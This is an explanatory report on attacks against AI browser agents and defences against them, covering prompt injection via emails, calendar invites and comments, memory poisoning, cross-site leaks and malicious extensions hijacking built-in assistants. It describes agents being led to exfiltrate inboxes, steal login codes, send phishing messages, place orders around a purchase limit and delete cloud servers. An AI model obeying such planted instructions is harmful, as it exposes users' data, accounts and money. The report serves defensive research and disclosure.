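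LayerX concludes that the agents stopped applying their safety rules once the game had convinced them that the situation wasn't real. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that the game presented the last step as finding and copying a hidden code. The agents may also simply not have recognised the theft, if all they saw was a request to copy some text. The test had no version without the wrong answers, so it can't show how much the strange rules contributed.

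The test conditions favoured the attacker. The login details were in a harmless text file that LayerX had prepared, and the user was signed in to GitHub. The user also had to send the agent to a stranger's puzzle, which is less common than asking for a summary. LayerX doesn't report how many attempts it made or how often they failed, so its result shows that six products had the same weakness, but not how likely the attack was to succeed against each.

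### An email, an invitation and a comment

Zenity's attacks required much less from the user. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity presented a group of attacks, called PleaseFix, against Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that Zenity first demonstrated the flaw on Comet in March.

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack that started with an email. A test user asked Claude in Chrome to summarize recent messages, one of which contained hidden instructions. The agent can run small programs on web pages, and the instructions got it to run one the researchers had written. The program copied the inbox to the researchers' server. Another version gave the researchers' account access to every file in the user's Google Drive, and changing the password afterwards would not have removed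 that access.

The program could also read new emails as they arrived, including login and password-reset codes. The researchers used these codes to take over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts, and the user still received the summary they had asked for. The Claude account contained the user's earlier chats and uploaded files, so a single email could expose years of private conversations.

Claude in Chrome has a mode that asks the user before acting, but Zenity's attack worked in that mode too. The extension could run programs on a page without separate permission for that website. In the Google Drive attack, the user saw a request for approval, but it described a reasonable-sounding plan to read emails and help with Drive.

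To attack Comet, the researchers used a calendar invitation that looked like a genuine meeting request. Comet read files on the user's computer and opened their password manager, 1Password. The researchers took all the stored passwords and locked the user out. The 1Password attack required the extension to be installed and unlocked, as it often is while someone is using their computer.

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes an attack on the Atlas browser that began with a comment under a popular post on X. A test user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread. The comment directed Atlas to the researchers' website, which presented further tasks as part of the sign-up. Atlas then opened WhatsApp, read the contact list and sent everyone on it a phishing message that appeared to come from someone they knew.

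Zenity considers Atlas the best protected AI browser it has tested. The researchers' first attack failed because Atlas recognised their page as a hacking demonstration. Atlas also had filters that looked for injected instructions and checked whether the user really wanted to act on a sensitive site, and its model had a rule to ask before sending messages. All of these safeguards relied on judging what the text seemed to mean, and the researchers eventually found a way to present the text that got past them.

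In a second attack, Atlas filled a shopping cart on Amazon and changed the delivery address to the researchers'. A fixed limit in the browser's code stopped it from pressing the final purchase button, and the researchers could not get past it in a couple of days of attempts. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus charged it to the user's card. OpenAI's limit worked as designed, but it covered only the purchase button, not orders placed through Rufus.

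Zenity also used Comet, Gemini and Edge to reach developer tools on the user's computer. According to Notebookcheck, Gemini deleted servers in the user's cloud account and Edge corrupted a database. Most people don't have cloud servers or databases, so the attacks through email, calendars and social media are more relevant to them.

### An assistant with no browser of its own to hijack

Users who connect a chatbot to their email can face the same risk without installing an AI browser. In 2025, the security company Radware demonstrated this with an attack it called ShadowLeak, which targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that gathers material and writes a report.

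The researchers sent a test user an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked Deep Research to go through their inbox, it followed the hidden instructions and collected personal details from another message. It then added those details to a web address belonging to the researchers and opened the address, which sent them the details. This happened on OpenAI's computers, so security software on the user's own device had nothing to detect. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early September.

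Fixing one such route doesn't close the others. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes another flaw, since fixed, in ChatGPT's web page preview feature. The flaw let attackers extract chats even in Lockdown Mode, which restricts ChatGPT to make such theft harder.

### What the companies fixed

Most of what is known about fixes for the browser attacks comes from the researchers who found the flaws. The table gives the latest status that they or news outlets reported.

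| Attack | Product | Reported to the company | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave: hidden Reddit comment | Comet | July 2025 | Partly fixed in August 2025 |
| Brave: faint text in a screenshot | Comet | October 2025 | Unclear |
| Brave: visible text on a page | Fellou | August 2025 | Unclear |
| BioShocking | ChatGPT Atlas | October 2025 | Fixed |
| BioShocking | Comet | October 2025 | Perplexity closed the report without a fix |
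| BioShocking | Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | October 2025 | No response |
| BioShocking | Claude in Chrome | January 2026 | Anthropic's fix failed |
| PleaseFix: email | Claude in Chrome | December 2025 and January 2026 | Not fixed as of August 2026 |
| PleaseFix: calendar invitation | Comet | By March 2026 | Fixed in part |
| PleaseFix: comment on X | ChatGPT Atlas | January 2026 | Not fixed as of August 2026 |

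Perplexity made several rounds of repairs to Comet in response to the calendar attack. It blocked the browser's access to the computer's files, and Zenity got around the block twice, according to Notebookcheck. OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026) notes that some weaknesses remained because of the browser's default settings. Whether Atlas still has weaknesses may no longer matter, because Notebookcheck reported on 7 August that OpenAI would shut that browser down two days later.

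The companies disagreed about whether these were flaws. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some fixed the problems Zenity had found, while others argued that their products were working as intended. Anthropic's bug-reporting programme closed Zenity's first report as "informative", a label for reports that don't call for a specific fix, and Anthropic said the second was ineligible. OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks" and said it was still working to make agents more resistant.

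Zenity accepts that no patch can remove the underlying weakness, because an agent has to read pages and act on them. Companies should still block the steps of an attack that they can. Atlas's purchase limit shows that a company can block a particular action completely. LayerX argues that asking the user before the agent copied anything from GitHub would have stopped BioShocking. Such a question only helps if the user learns from it what the agent is about to do, and the plan that Zenity's test user approved did not mention giving a stranger access to their files.

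### What a staged attack proves

A demonstration proves that an attack is possible on one version of a product under conditions the researchers chose. The researchers decide which accounts are signed in and what the user asks for, and they can keep rewriting the malicious text until the attack works. Zenity, for example, spent days on Atlas. The results don't show how often the same email would work on a stranger's computer, where the attacker can't see what went wrong.

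Many of the researchers also benefit from alarming results. Zenity announced $125 million in new funding in the same week as its conference talk, and its account of that week ends with an invitation to book a product demonstration. LayerX sells browser security and has agreed to a takeover by Akamai, a larger security company. *New BioShocking attack manipulates AI browser into data theft* (Noa, 2026) explains the attack on LayerX's website, alongside links to the company's products.

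These interests are a reason to doubt claims about how urgent or widespread the danger is, but not to assume that the attacks are fake. OpenAI fixed one of them and acknowledged the risk behind another. The University of Washington researchers, who weren't selling a security product, also attacked Atlas successfully. Even without a failure rate, knowing that one message could expose the whole inbox helps a user decide whether to give an agent access to their email.

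Incident statistics can also include staged attacks as if they were real. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. Its summary of the Zenity talk says the flaws caused "significant harm to users' privacy and property", but the victims in Zenity's demonstrations were test accounts.

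### Attacks on the open web

Most of the real attempts found on public web pages are crude. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches of two other databases brought the total to about 15,400 instructions.

Website owners had placed about 81% of the archived instructions on their own sites. Many wanted to keep AI systems from copying their content or to find out whether a visitor was a bot. The most common instruction was to return random numbers. Fewer than 2% were in comments or other user posts, the route that Brave and Zenity used.

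Google's security researchers reached a similar conclusion in 2026. They used an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. They found pranks, attempts to improve a site's search ranking and some malicious instructions, including one meant to make an AI system email its user's password file and stored login keys. But Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the researchers as saying they saw few advanced attacks, which suggested that criminals weren't yet using published research on such attacks on a large scale.

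Unit 42 describes twelve cases from the web traffic and pages its company monitors. One page contained instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and others contained instructions to buy running shoes, pay for a subscription or donate. About 6% of the attempts were meant to trigger unauthorised payments like these. The largest group, at 29%, was only meant to make an AI system produce irrelevant text, such as the word "cabbage" five million times.

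Unit 42 grades the severity of these attempts by what the attacker wanted, not by what happened, so an instruction telling an AI to delete its database counts as critical even though a home user's browser agent probably has no database to delete. The most elaborate page advertised military glasses, in what Unit 42 considers a scam, and contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI ad checker to approve the advert. If that had worked, the advert could have reached people who had never used an AI browser, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against such a system.

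All these searches are better at finding crude attacks than clever ones. Khodayari and colleagues looked for 3,963 known phrases, and the Google team also searched for known patterns. LayerX's puzzle might contain none of them. Google left social media for a later study, and searches of public pages don't cover private emails or calendar invitations. The low numbers are good evidence that ordinary web pages rarely contain such instructions, but little evidence about what arrives in people's inboxes.

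In August 2026, Zenity reported that attackers had copied legitimate "skills", sets of instructions that people install to teach an AI agent a new task. The copies were harmless at first. Once they had built up a good record, the attackers added instructions to search for passwords and access keys and send them out. The affected group of skills had more than a million installs before the companies hosting them removed the listings. That figure doesn't show how many people lost anything, and the attackers mainly targeted software developers.

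In its cases, Unit 42 doesn't identify an ordinary user who lost data or money through a hijacked browser agent. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because researchers who scan web pages can see the instructions but can't see into the accounts of people whose agents read them. The users may not know either. In Zenity's email attack, the user got a normal inbox summary and would have had to check Google Drive's sharing settings to discover that a stranger could open their files.

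## How browser agents break the separation between websites

Zenity's attack on Atlas started with a comment on X and ended with messages from the user's WhatsApp account. In an ordinary browser, no comment on X can open WhatsApp and read the contact list.

### A bank page next to a hostile page

Suppose a user is signed in to her bank's website in one tab and has a hostile website open in another. Both sites can run programs in her browser. If browsers had no rule against it, a program on the hostile page could read her balance from the bank's tab.

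The same-origin policy prevents this. A page's origin is the protocol, host name and port in its address. The browser lets a program read or change only content from the program's own origin. The match has to be exact, so changing "http" to "https" in an address changes the origin.

The policy also applies when a website embeds a page from a different site in a frame, as many do with adverts. The advert and the page around it can't read each other's contents without permission.

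These limits apply to programs. The user can still copy her account number from the bank's page and paste it into the other tab, because browsers are designed on the assumption that she means to do so. A browser agent has much the same freedom. It can read both pages, keep their contents in one prompt and type into either. If it obeys an instruction on the hostile page to enter her balance there, the attacker gets the balance without the hostile page's own program ever touching the bank's page, so the browser's rule is never broken.

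### Seven browsers and a woman called Alice

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, the University of Washington study mentioned earlier, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven AI browsers in late January and early February 2026. They assumed that attackers would keep finding prompt injections that work, so instead of trying to invent new ones, they examined what each browser would let its agent do after an injection succeeded.

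The researchers' test pages contained facts about an invented woman called Alice. The main page listed cats as animals she liked, a page embedded in it listed horses, and a page in another tab listed koalas. Text that the browser didn't display listed donkeys. The researchers asked each agent which animals Alice liked. An answer that included horses, for example, showed that the agent had read the embedded page. They ran the test with the extra pages on the same site as the main page, and again with the extra pages on a different site.

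The researchers also checked whether the agent read what the user had typed, whether it would type into a page itself, and whether it used old chats when answering questions about a new page. Agents don't always behave the same way, so they counted one success as a "yes". When an agent failed, they tried at least three more times in fresh chats.

| AI browser | Reads embedded pages from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Reads hidden text | Types when the user asks |
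|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | Yes | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in Auto Browse mode |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
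| Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |

A browser agent is dangerous when it can both read another site's content and type into a page. Copilot read every open tab without asking, but it wouldn't type into a page, which blocks the most direct way to pass on stolen data. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude in Chrome could both read and type, and they could read passwords that the screen showed only as dots.

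A "no" in the table can mean that the browser makes something impossible or only that the model declined to do it. Firefox is the clearest example of a limit set by the browser. When the user clicks a button to summarise a page, Firefox sends the model the text of the outer page but not the text of embedded pages, so no prompt injection can make the model reveal the embedded text. Ordinary Atlas sometimes included embedded text in its summaries in early trials but didn't in the final tests, which suggests that the model could still reach the text and was declining to use it. An attacker may be able to get the model to use it anyway.

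### The attack on Atlas and the companies' replies

Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that a web page could steal content from another site through Atlas's Agent Mode. Their test page embedded a page from another site and contained an instruction for the agent. When the user asked for a summary, Atlas included the embedded page's content and typed the summary into a form on the outer page. The form then submitted automatically to the researchers' server.

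The attack also worked in the other direction, with the embedded page stealing text from the page around it. This version is more worrying in practice because a page that the user is signed in to may well contain an advert from an outside company. A hostile page can't easily embed someone's bank account, since many private websites refuse to appear inside other sites or don't receive the user's login cookie there.

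Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet had the access that this attack needs, but they refused Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple instructions. The same access would let a hostile page forge actions, such as filling in and submitting a form on another site. Claude in Chrome carried an extra risk because it could run its own code inside any page. In one test, a page embedded in another got Claude to alter the outer page, although only after the user had confirmed. Zenity used this ability to run code to copy an inbox, so the earlier refusals were not a reliable barrier.

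They conclude that in such browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. That is much weaker protection than the browser's own check, which compares two origins and produces the same result every time, however persuasive a hostile page is. A model is not guaranteed to refuse such a page's instructions every time.

The researchers gave all seven companies more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers describe as thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox's maker had not replied when the paper came out.

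OpenAI's objection has some merit because the Atlas test used a simplified instruction. But the study examined what happens after an injection succeeds, and Zenity's attack through X showed that an injection could succeed against Atlas. OpenAI has since discontinued Atlas, and the other browsers may have changed since February. The paper recommends that users avoid AI browsers for now, while Roesner and Kohlbrenner's web page for the public only advises caution, especially with Claude in Chrome.

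### The same weakness in unnamed products

The security company Trail of Bits found similar flaws in several AI browsers. It doesn't name them, because their makers declined to coordinate on publication. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the agent's surroundings into four "trust zones":

- the chat, including the agent's record of what it has read and done
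- the outside companies' servers that run the model
- the websites the user visits, each of which should be separate from the others
- the rest of the internet, including anything an attacker controls

Data can cross between these zones in four harmful ways. Hostile text can enter the chat from the internet, and private data can enter it from a website where the user is signed in. The agent can also use the chat's contents to change something on the user's websites, or send those contents out to the internet. Each crossing may look harmless on its own, since an agent has to read pages to be useful. Stealing data across sites requires hostile text, private data and a way to send that data out, which are the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

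Trail of Bits used a document to get a browser agent to open another website where the user was signed in and pass on the name it found there. Limiting the agent to approved websites did not reliably stop data from leaving, because the agent could put the data into the web address it tried to open.

In another attack, a user asked for a summary of a page, and the agent opened a login link it found there. The link silently signed the user in to the attacker's account. This sent no data out at first, but the attacker could have seen anything the user then typed, thinking the account was their own.

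### How often attacks between sites succeed

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often such attacks work. They built SOPBench, a set of tests with ten kinds of page that hold private information, including imitation banks, mailboxes and pharmacies. Five more kinds imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, where a leak would reach other people. An AI model generated most of the pages, so the tests exposed nobody's real data.

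In a typical test, the user asks the agent to do a task involving a prescription on a pharmacy's website. The user then goes to a Reddit post and asks the agent to write a comment. The agent has left the pharmacy's page, but the prescription is still in its record of the session. The post contains an attacker's instruction to include the prescription details in the comment. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the information the attacker wanted.

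Atlas leaked the information in about two-thirds of 150 runs, and Comet did so at a similar rate with each of three models. The researchers had to operate both browsers by hand and ran each pair of pages only three times, so the results for any single pair are unreliable.

They could test the open-source browsers much more thoroughly. In one of these, BrowserOS running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, attacks the researchers wrote by hand succeeded on Reddit pages in 3% to 42% of runs, depending on the kind of private information. The range rose to between 31% and 73% when another AI model repeatedly rewrote the attack text and kept the versions that worked best. A low success rate against a fixed attack is therefore weak evidence that a browser is safe, because a real attacker can also keep revising the attack.

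Results were worst on Google Forms, where hand-written attacks succeeded in 81% to 100% of runs in the same browser. The attacker controls everything on a form, and people expect a form to ask for information, so the agent may have been less likely to treat the request as suspicious.

Without an attacker, private data leaked in every run when the private page was embedded in the other one, but in no run when BrowserOS visited the two pages one after the other.

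That 100% figure sounds worse than it is. The user had asked the agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box on it, and the agent did so. The leak happened because the user didn't ask the agent to treat the embedded part separately and may not have known that it came from another site. Such leaks should also be less common in real browsing than in the test, because many private sites refuse to be embedded.

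### Labelling information with its source

Wang and colleagues also built a defence called SOPGuard and added it to BrowserOS. It labels everything the agent reads with the origin of the page it came from. If the agent reads three payments on the bank's website and works out their average, the average also gets the bank's label, even though that number doesn't appear on any page. Before the agent types anything into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If they differ, it stops the agent and shows the user a message that names both sites and has "Approve" and "Deny" buttons.

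It is difficult to work out where a piece of text came from, because an agent may have visited ten websites before writing it. SOPGuard asks the model which earlier pieces of information it used, since labelling the text with all ten sites would mean constantly interrupting the user over harmless text. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, the resulting labels had an average overlap of at least 95.5% with those of human annotators for up to ten sites. A smaller model made more mistakes.

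This brings back some of the original weakness, because an attacker can also try to mislead the model about its sources. Wang and colleagues tested such attacks on 100 cases and found that they raised the number of leaks only slightly, even when another model kept improving the attack. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may be possible.

In the main tests, SOPGuard reduced the leaks to zero. The agent completed about as many tasks as before, but they took between 2.07% and 5.79% longer, and the extra questions to the model cost money. These drawbacks are small for a protection that doesn't require the user to switch on a setting or learn what an origin is.

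But SOPGuard still relies on the user to refuse a leak. The zero means that SOPGuard interrupted the leaks, but a real person might still have approved them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people often fail to notice or act on security warnings, and they warn that frequent requests make people less careful. SOPGuard's message at least names the site the information came from and the site it would go to, which gives the user more information than the vague plan in Zenity's Google Drive attack did.

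### When a saved note loses its source

Tracking sources becomes harder when an agent remembers information from one task to the next. Near the end of their tests, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet what it knew about Alice. It gave a single list of seven animals, drawn from past conversations and several pages. If an attacker had owned one of those pages and written there that Alice liked monkeys, Comet might have added monkeys to the list.

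An agent can harm users by saving false information and using it later. Suppose a user visits a fake copy of her bank's website with a false phone number. The agent might recognise the page as a fake but still save its contents. Weeks later, she asks for her bank's number, and the agent gives her the false one because its memory no longer shows where the number came from. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. It doesn't require prompt injection, because the page only has to contain false information. ITPro describes an example from the security company Forcepoint in which an agent saves hidden text from a web page as a fact and later recommends a fake travel provider.

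An attacker can also leave an instruction in the agent's memory. *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a seller hides an instruction in a product page for a games controller accessory. The agent visits the page while shopping, and the browser saves a record of the visit. Days later, the user asks the agent to look for good games on Reddit. The agent retrieves the shopping record because it is also about games, follows the seller's instruction and posts a glowing review of the product.

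Permissions for individual websites don't prevent this, because the browser checks which site the agent is on but not which site the instruction came from. The agent may have no access to Reddit while it is shopping, but the instruction takes effect only later, after the user has given the agent permission to use Reddit.

Zou and colleagues tested six models on about 280 pairs of tasks on different websites. The attack succeeded in up to 32.5% of cases with GPT-5-mini and 23.4% with GPT-5.2. Both figures come from tests in which the researchers made the browser ignore 40% of the agent's clicks, reverse its scrolling and scramble its typing. The hidden text told the agent to act if it ran into such problems, so the agent may have followed it as a way to fix them.

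When the browser worked normally, the same hidden text succeeded in only 3.6% of cases with GPT-5-mini and 6.4% with GPT-5.2, so the malfunctions explain most of both results. But even without malfunctions, a different text disguised as an urgent system message succeeded in 22.3% of cases with GPT-5.2 and 2.5% with GPT-5-mini. The poisoned record was always in the agent's memory during these tests, so the figures don't account for the chance that a real browser would never save or retrieve it. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

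Agents often follow hostile instructions that they have saved. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested general AI agents rather than browsers. In one example, an imported note contains an instruction to name a different company as the recipient of a reimbursement. The agent saves the instruction as a rule and keeps it after someone removes the note. When the user asks for an ordinary expense summary in a new session, the agent produces a complete summary with the wrong recipient.

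Across four combinations of agent and model, saved instructions changed the later decision in 59% to 76% of cases. In more than half of the cases, the agent also finished the user's task without doing anything that looked unusual, so the user would have had little reason to check. These percentages include only cases in which the agent had saved the instruction, and the test included a request to adopt a working rule, which encouraged the agent to save it.

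Saving the instruction may be the harder step for an attacker. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studied two coding agents that keep their memory in files, and found it difficult to make them overwrite those files by showing them hostile text from outside. Instructions already in the files could affect both current and later sessions. The difficulty of overwriting memory is reassuring for agents that decide what to save, but it offers less protection in a browser that automatically records every page its agent reads, because the attacker only needs the agent to visit a page containing the instruction.

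### A rule that still lets agents be useful

The safest way to restore the separation would be to stop agents from moving anything between websites, but many people use agents to do exactly that. A user may want an agent to collect laptop prices from several shops and put them into a table in an online notebook. The invoice job also requires the agent to take an amount from an email and enter it on a bank's website.

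Trail of Bits proposes a simple rule that shows how much a strict separation would restrict an agent. An agent that hasn't read any page yet may contact any site. After it has read pages from one site, it may contact only that site. Once it has read pages from two or more sites, it may not contact any, because nobody can tell which of them influenced its next step. This would stop most thefts between sites, but it would also stop the laptop comparison at the second shop.

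*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team that includes Microsoft researchers, argues that the boundary between websites is the wrong one to enforce, because some harmful transfers never cross it. If an agent copies a user's home address from her account page into a public comment on the same site, SOPGuard doesn't intervene because both pages have the same origin. Trail of Bits demonstrated a similar problem on Instagram, where a hostile direct message got the agent to collect the names of the user's contacts.

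Their alternative, also called SPIDES, asks about the information and not just the website. It keeps track of whether a stranger could have written a piece of text and which sites may receive it. Two rules then decide what the agent can do without asking:

- The agent may take actions that could affect the user's accounts, such as placing an order, only if no text from an untrusted source has influenced the decision or the details.
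- The agent may send private information to a site that is allowed to have it. It may send it elsewhere only if no untrusted text has influenced the decision.

If an action breaks these rules, the browser has to ask the user for approval. The laptop comparison can go ahead because the prices are public and the notebook may receive them, as long as saving them doesn't depend on untrusted text. The invoice payment would need approval because the amount and account number came from an email that a stranger could have written.

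To apply the rules, SPIDES replaces private and untrusted text with placeholders before the agent sees the page. On a shop's page, the agent would see the product and its price but only a placeholder for a customer's review. A separate model that can't take actions can read and summarise the review. The agent can also ask to see the review, but from then on SPIDES treats everything the agent decides as possibly influenced by untrusted text.

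Zverev and colleagues tested this on 28 imitation websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the model as soon as it reads hostile instructions. None of the attacks succeeded against SPIDES, while 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. This is consistent with the earlier test in which no attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, because the new test included attacks it wasn't designed to stop. Nearly half of the new attacks stayed within one website, and half aimed at unwanted actions instead of data theft.

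SPIDES offers stronger protection than SOPGuard but asked for approval more often, on average 1.84 times per completed task compared with 0.22. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent completed 86% of the ordinary tasks, compared with about 91% without any protection. The estimated cost of running a task roughly doubled. The tests assumed that users always approved harmless requests and refused harmful ones.

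The largest obstacle is that SPIDES relies on website owners to mark which parts of their pages are private and which parts strangers wrote. Only the owner reliably knows this, since a review and a product description can look the same to a browser. Zverev and colleagues compare this marking to adding descriptions for blind users, which many sites already do. But if a site marks nothing, SPIDES does not protect its private pages, because it treats unmarked text on a trusted site as public and safe.

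## How browser extensions hijack the built-in AI or copy chats

A browser extension is a small program, usually from an online store, that users add to their browser for a feature such as blocking adverts or correcting spelling. A malicious extension can take control of the browser's AI assistant or copy conversations from a chatbot's website. Even perfect separation between websites would not protect users from such an extension once they have installed it.

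### What an extension may do

An extension needs permissions, which the user often grants all at once when installing it. A spelling checker has to read and change what the user types on almost every website. An ad blocker also has to change the browser's network traffic so that adverts never load. People are used to agreeing because such requests are common. According to TechRound, a technology news site, most extensions in the Chrome store, including popular ones such as Grammarly and Loom, can read and change web pages.

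Unit 42 describes browser security as a hierarchy. Extensions rank above web pages, so an extension is allowed to read and change a page. The browser ranks above both, and an extension is not allowed to control the browser or another extension.

A malicious extension that has permission to read every page can read a user's email whenever she opens her inbox in a tab. But it can't normally search the files on her computer or switch on her camera. Some built-in AI assistants can do both, so an attacker with a limited extension has a lot to gain by taking over the assistant.

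### The flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel

The Gemini panel in Chrome displays a web page that users can also open in an ordinary tab. Chrome deliberately lets extensions alter the page in a tab, where it has no special powers. In the panel, Chrome gives the page much wider access to the computer.

Unit 42 found that Chrome failed to stop extensions from altering the page once it was inside the panel. An extension with basic permissions could insert its own code by changing the traffic as the panel loaded. That code then had all the panel's powers, including ones the extension lacked.

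In its report to Google, Unit 42 showed that an ordinary extension could start the camera and microphone without asking, read local files and take screenshots of any website with an encrypted connection, which includes practically every bank and email service. It could also show a fake page inside the Gemini panel to trick the user into entering a password. People have good reason to trust the panel because it is part of the browser. The user only had to open the panel by clicking the Gemini button.

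The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-0628 in the public catalogue of software flaws. The American cybersecurity agency CISA rated its severity 8.8 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026). Unit 42 reported it on 23 October 2025, and Google fixed it in early January 2026. No criminals are known to have used it. Unit 42's parent company sells a browser designed to prevent such attacks, but Google reproduced the flaw itself, so there is little reason to doubt the flaw existed.

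### One extension against five AI assistants

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published an attack called BragJack, in which one extension took control of the AI in five products. The five included Gemini, whose flaw Weizman had already described publicly in March.

The Hacker News explains that all five products have a similar design. One part of the AI runs in the browser and can perform actions such as viewing the screen, opening files and clicking. The other part runs on the company's servers and selects the actions. The browser part accepts commands from only one trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai in Comet.

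An extension can't send commands to the browser directly, but it can change web pages, including the trusted page. Weizman's extension needed two common permissions, one for changing pages and one for changing network traffic, to put its own code into the trusted page. From there, it sent commands to the browser as if it were the AI company.

| Product | What the extension could do | Known response | Reward paid |
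|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Read files, take screenshots, use the camera and microphone, leak the browser profile | Fixed in January 2026 | $7,000 |
| Comet | Control the agent, read files, take screenshots, leak the browser profile and browsing history | Paid a reward | $7,000 |
| Copilot in Edge | Control the agent | Fixed on 2 July 2026 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | Paid a reward | $900 |
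| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | Paid a reward | $600 |

Comet was the worst affected because Perplexity had built the whole browser around its AI and given the agent broad powers. An extension that controls an agent can do serious harm even when the agent can't read local files. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the extension got an agent to summarise the user's emails and send them out.

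The attack works only if the malicious extension is already running in the victim's browser. The Hacker News mentions a single click when describing the attack but lists no clicks when comparing the products. That click may be the one that opens the assistant, as in the Gemini case. The researchers demonstrated these attacks but did not find criminals using them.

Microsoft's flaw received a severity score of only 4.2. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no entry in the public catalogue and rest on the account of Forever Security, which sells security products. The rewards suggest the three companies took the reports seriously, but Trent mentions patches only from Google and Microsoft.

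An extension that can already read and change every page gains less from hijacking the AI than it might seem, because it can read the user's webmail on its own. Hijacking matters most when the AI can reach something the extension can't, such as the files and camera in Chrome.

### How AI browsers separate the agent from web pages

A hostile web page can sometimes send an agent false commands without the help of a malicious extension. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) examines how this could happen in two open-source AI browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and in seven extensions that add AI features to Chrome. The most popular of these extensions, Sider, has six million users. The researchers left out browsers whose code isn't public because they are much harder to analyse in this detail.

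Modern browsers run each website in its own process, a running program with its own memory. If a hostile site exploits a bug and takes over its process, it still can't reach the user's bank site, which runs in another process. Browser makers call this site isolation, and it enforces the same-origin policy even when part of the browser has failed.

The nine AI products extend this design to the agent by keeping it separate from the processes that display web pages. The user types a request into a task panel, which passes it to the agent. The agent sends the request to a model and carries out the steps the model returns. To read and click on pages, most of the products also place a small script in each page and exchange messages with it.

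Lee and colleagues found that this message channel undermines the separation. If an agent opens a hostile page, the page may exploit a bug to take over the process that runs it. In an ordinary browser, the attacker would then need a second bug, which is usually much harder to find, to reach other websites. In an AI browser, the attacker can send the agent a message in the task panel's format, such as an instruction to go to Gmail. The agent doesn't check where the message came from and treats it as the user's request.

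The same weakness lets an attacker request the agent's stored data. Many of the products kept chat histories or the keys to AI accounts in storage that scripts in web pages could read. HARPA AI used storage that web pages can't open directly, but its developer built a message channel that returned the contents on request.

The forged requests worked on eight of the nine products. They failed on WebPilot because it can do little more than summarise pages. The attack on stored data worked on all nine. In seven of them, one attack or the other exposed the user's chat history.

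In one demonstration, a user had asked an extension called Nanobrowser to find candidates for a job. A hostile web page read that conversation, then got the extension's AI agent to write a recruitment email containing a malicious link. The agent sent it from the user's Gmail account, so the recipient would have had good reason to trust it.

These attacks take much more skill than writing a hidden comment on Reddit, because the attacker first needs a bug in the browser that they can exploit. Lee and colleagues used an older version of Chromium, the software that Chrome and many other browsers are built on, with two known bugs. An up-to-date browser would have blocked that exact attack, but new bugs appear regularly. The researchers counted about six memory errors a month in Chrome between 2023 and 2025. On average, at least one bug every two months would have let an attacker run code in a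 page's process.

They also argue that ordinary prompt injection is unlikely to carry an agent through so many steps. This may be too optimistic, because Zenity's attack on Atlas took several steps and began with a single comment on X.

### What a patch can close

The agent can block forged requests by checking who sent them. The browser already labels each message with its sender, and a hijacked page can't change that label. Lee and colleagues show that a few lines of code are enough for the agent to reject any request that didn't come from its own task panel.

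In the extension attacks, the false command comes through a channel reserved for the user or the AI company. Training a model to distrust web pages won't help, because the command doesn't appear to come from one. But ordinary software can control who uses the channel, so Google and Microsoft could protect their users with an update. No such check exists for prompt injection, because the agent is supposed to read the page that contains the hostile text.

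Trail of Bits compares the flaws it found in AI browsers to two old kinds of web attack. In cross-site scripting, an attacker's code runs inside a website the user trusts. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile site makes the browser send a request the user never intended. Web developers have spent decades building defences against both, and makers of AI browsers can build on that work.
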